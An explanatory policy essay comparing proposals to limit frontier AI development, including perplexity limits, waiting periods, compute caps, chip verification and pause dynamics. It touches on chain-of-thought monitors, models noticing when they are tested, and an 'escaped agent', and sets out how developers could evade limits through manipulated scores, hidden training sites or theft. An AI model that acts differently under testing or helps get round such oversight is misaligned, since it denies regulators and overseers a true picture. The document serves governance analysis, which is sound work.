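Pachocki wants developers to stop at an agreed level until they reach a definite safety milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They would then agree on a new limit and milestone. He expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models become better at noticing testing and training. He also thinks AI could produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

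The proposal does not specify a first limit or a starting date, according to do Rosario's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026). Altman endorsed it, but The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to it (*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026).

Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, partly because each company divides text into tokens differently. If two models predict a 500-character passage equally well, each might have a total loss of 100. A company that divides the passage into 100 tokens would then report a log-perplexity of 1.00, while one that divides it into 130 would report 0.77, although its model is no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so measuring loss per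 token would make its models look closer to the limit. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead solves this problem, since both models then score 0.20.

Differences in the test text are harder to deal with. Code is more predictable than poetry, and a model does better on text that resembles its training data. OpenAI's sample is private, so competitors cannot test their models on it. An inspector with a secret sample could test every company's models, but would have to make sure no company had trained on similar text.

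A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only part of a model's ability. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from reasoning and other training after pretraining, so a limit just below GPT-4's score would have missed it.

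Developers might also manipulate the measure. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a company could easily make its model's perplexity worse with little loss of the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures are easier to manipulate. He agrees that a rule covering only pretraining would be inadequate, and thinks developers should stop all training until they agree on rules.

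The flexible limit that Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November could take into account abilities that perplexity doesn't measure. But somebody would have to decide what counts as surpassing people, since a model can be far better than any person at mathematics and still fail at simple practical tasks. The limit would rise as developers showed that they had controlled the risks, so it also depends on who judges the evidence. If developers judge their own evidence, the limit could rise whenever they are ready to train the next model.

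Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. He would let a qualified public agency block the training or use of a model that crossed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety. He gives no values for the thresholds. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for preferring capability tests without naming a concrete alternative to perplexity.

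### Waiting periods for new models

Amodei's speed limit is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. Anthropic is testing the idea by waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one. Mynavi News reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days whenever a frontier model's abilities improve greatly. Safety research would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* compares the trial to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

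Suppose a company needs 30 days to develop a model that is 1.5 times as productive at AI research as its last one. Without a wait, it could do this 12 times in a year, which would make its models 130 times as productive. If it had to wait 90 days before starting each new model, and made no progress while waiting, it could do this only three times, which would make its models 3.4 times as productive.

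In practice some progress would continue, because researchers could keep working with older models. The wait also doesn't limit how much better each new model can be, so it would be much less useful against one sudden jump in ability than against a rapid series of small ones.

The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei wants in law. Developers would also have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Companies would have to let in independent evaluators, and the agency would enforce the capability thresholds.

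These powers go well beyond what Amodei asked for in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he modelled AI regulation on aviation and wanted the government to be able to block the deployment of unsafe models. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's accompanying plan covered developers that trained models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those developers would have faced tests and other duties, whereas MIRI's draft prohibits training runs a tenth as large.

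Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some safety experts think Amodei's November plan would still not stop the most dangerous advances. Much depends on whether an agency would refuse permission to train a model. If it had clear standards and no obligation to approve any model, its power to block training could amount to a halt.

### Better algorithms

Compute caps weaken as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 could be trained within the 10²⁴ FLOP limit after about 15 months. After a little over four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP, which would not need approval, could achieve what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. A regulator could keep lowering the thresholds, but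 would eventually have to monitor home computers.

The MIRI draft would therefore also prohibit research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, while allowing specialised tools such as self-driving cars. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the prohibited research, so governments would interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

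The draft's proposers call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the calculation needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could undermine a cap with little warning. Research is also easier to hide than a data centre, since a few people can work out an idea on paper, although testing it at scale still takes chips.

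A capability limit handles this problem better because it applies no matter how a developer reaches it. Mowshowitz reports that a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure. Stein-Perlman warns, however, that researchers would keep accumulating better methods while the limit held back only finished models. A waiting period has the same weakness because it delays only one source of new methods.

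### Hidden chips and stolen models

Training across many small sites could let a developer avoid inspection. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on up to 112 H100s spread across three continents, in clusters of eight. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, six times MIRI's lower threshold, yet no cluster was large enough to need monitoring under the draft. The run was still far below the upper threshold, which a developer with 1,000 such clusters could in theory exceed in a day and a half, though slow connections would make it take longer. The developer would also have to acquire 8,000 chips without being noticed by the people who track sales.

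Hidden computing would weaken capability limits and waiting periods too, because an evaluator can test only the models a company reveals. A company could obey every rule at its official site while training a stronger model at a secret data centre. All three kinds of limit therefore depend on knowing where the chips are, even if the law never mentions compute.

Theft creates different problems for each kind of limit. If spies copy a company's new model on the first day of a 90-day wait, they can use it for AI research at once, while its owner has to wait three months. A capability limit offers more protection if it stops the company from training the model, but none if it only bars release. A compute cap also prevents the model from existing. Thieves could still copy older models, or take research ideas that make a given amount of computing power go further.

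The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants stronger protection against theft and against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers without permission. Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI, though that figure doesn't show how many of them a thief could have used.

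MIRI's draft agreement was meant to take effect before anyone had trained a dangerous model. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that once a model can cause catastrophic harm or automate much of AI development, governments would have to control running models as well as training them, which would require more invasive measures. OpenAI has since rated Astra "Critical" for its hacking ability, and both OpenAI and Anthropic use their models to help build new ones. A 2027 version of the agreement would probably need something like Aguirre's cap on operation.

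### The burst after a pause

If factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods during a pause, developers can train much stronger models as soon as it ends. They would then skip the intermediate models that might have revealed problems while the problems were still small.

Suppose that the computing power available for training grows fourfold each year and better methods make it three times as productive. Together, these raise effective compute 12-fold a year. Suppose also that a dangerous model needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, which developers would reach in about two years and nine months without a pause. The effect of a two-year pause then depends on what continues during it:

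| What continues during the pause | Jump available when it ends | Delay to the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and research | 144-fold | None |
| Chip production only | 16-fold | 11 months |
| Research only | 9-fold | 13 months |
| Neither | None | 24 months |

The example exaggerates the burst because developers cannot immediately use everything they have stored up. A large training run takes months, and some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. Companies might also buy fewer chips if the law prevented them from training better models, although they would still want chips to run existing ones.

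A regulator can limit the burst by ending the pause gradually. If it let effective compute grow only 12-fold a year after the two-year pause, the dangerous model would arrive 24 months late regardless of what had accumulated during the pause. The limit has to cover better methods as well as chips. Pachocki's successive limits and Altman and Brockman's evolving limit would have a similar effect, because developers would reach a new limit soon after passing the old one.

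A waiting period causes a smaller burst. It lasts only two or three months and does not stop training, so developers have less unused progress to release when it ends.

The possibility of a burst is a strong argument against a short, sudden pause that everyone expects to end on a fixed date. It is much weaker against a halt that also covers research, or against limits that rise slowly. Even a pause that doesn't delay the dangerous model might help if developers moved staff and computing power to safety research while it lasted.

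### Could inspectors catch a violation?

Researchers have proposed ways to check training without giving inspectors a company's secrets. In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit suggested that AI chips could regularly record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a detailed record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to confirm that the record and the fingerprints matched. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. If a developer misused 1,000 of a million registered chips, a random sample of 3,000 would include at least one of them 95% of the time.

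This method cannot detect unregistered chips. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues therefore proposed six largely independent layers of verification, which combine security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and information from people such as whistleblowers. If each layer had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, and the layers were fully independent, a violation would go undetected less than 2% of the time. The group cautions that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these tools.

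Detection also has to come early enough for others to act. The MIRI draft lets countries keep their chips in monitored sites, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it possible to break out quickly. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with a million H100s, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six days. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might increase the time needed to break out to a decade or more, but it would deprive everyone of the AI services they already use.

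If the United States or China broke the agreement, the other would have few good options. Sanctions work slowly, and an attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start a war worse than many of the harms the agreement was meant to prevent. The most credible penalty might be for the other country to resume development too. That threat could deter a government that wants to avoid a race, but not one that expects to win within weeks.

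Enforcement would also give governments more power over their own citizens. Inspectors would watch data centres, officials would question researchers, and a regime could use either power against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled superintelligence poses a greater threat to freedom, since as few as one to ten people might control it. That reply is weaker if superintelligence is many decades away, because people would live with the surveillance for a long time before gaining much from it.

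Narayanan and Kapoor would object that resilience is a better answer than restriction. Scher and colleagues support better defences but expect at least one AI-enabled technology, perhaps a biological weapon, to be much easier to use than to defend against. Neither side can settle this by pointing to past technologies, because they disagree about how much superintelligence would differ from them.

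### What governments have agreed to

The main US national agreement on advanced AI is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes it as a framework with four layers of oversight that relies mainly on the industry to regulate itself. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company could ignore it without breaking the law. Altman thinks discussing perplexity could help the companies keep their promise to develop common safety standards.

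The United States and China have started to talk about the dangers of AI. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September, the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel could help prevent either country from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack, but it does not restrict what either country builds.

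The next exchange was due by November, when China was to host the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. At the end of November, Amodei still cited the danger from authoritarian states as a reason not to stop. A shared limit therefore seems to have remained far off.

Neither government shows much interest in slowing down. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". China's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, aims for more than 90% take-up of AI devices and agents by 2030. The plan does not by itself rule out an agreement, because China could use existing models widely under a cap on new training. But a country that builds its economy around AI will probably want better models.

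MIRI's draft depends on cooperation between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only these two countries stopped, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for a full agreement, and suggest starting with transparency and measures to build trust, which the new dialogue could begin to provide.

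American law may change sooner. Democrats won sweeping victories in the November midterm elections, and do Rosario expects a clash over AI between Trump and the Democratic Congress that takes office in January 2027. Some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee on AI. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, which goes much further than Amodei's principles.

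Trump opposes broad restrictions and could veto a bill, which Congress could override only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Supporters of a strict law would therefore need many Republican votes or have to attach AI rules to spending or defence bills that Trump wants to sign. Individual states could also act. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, which would matter most if Congress passed only a weak law.
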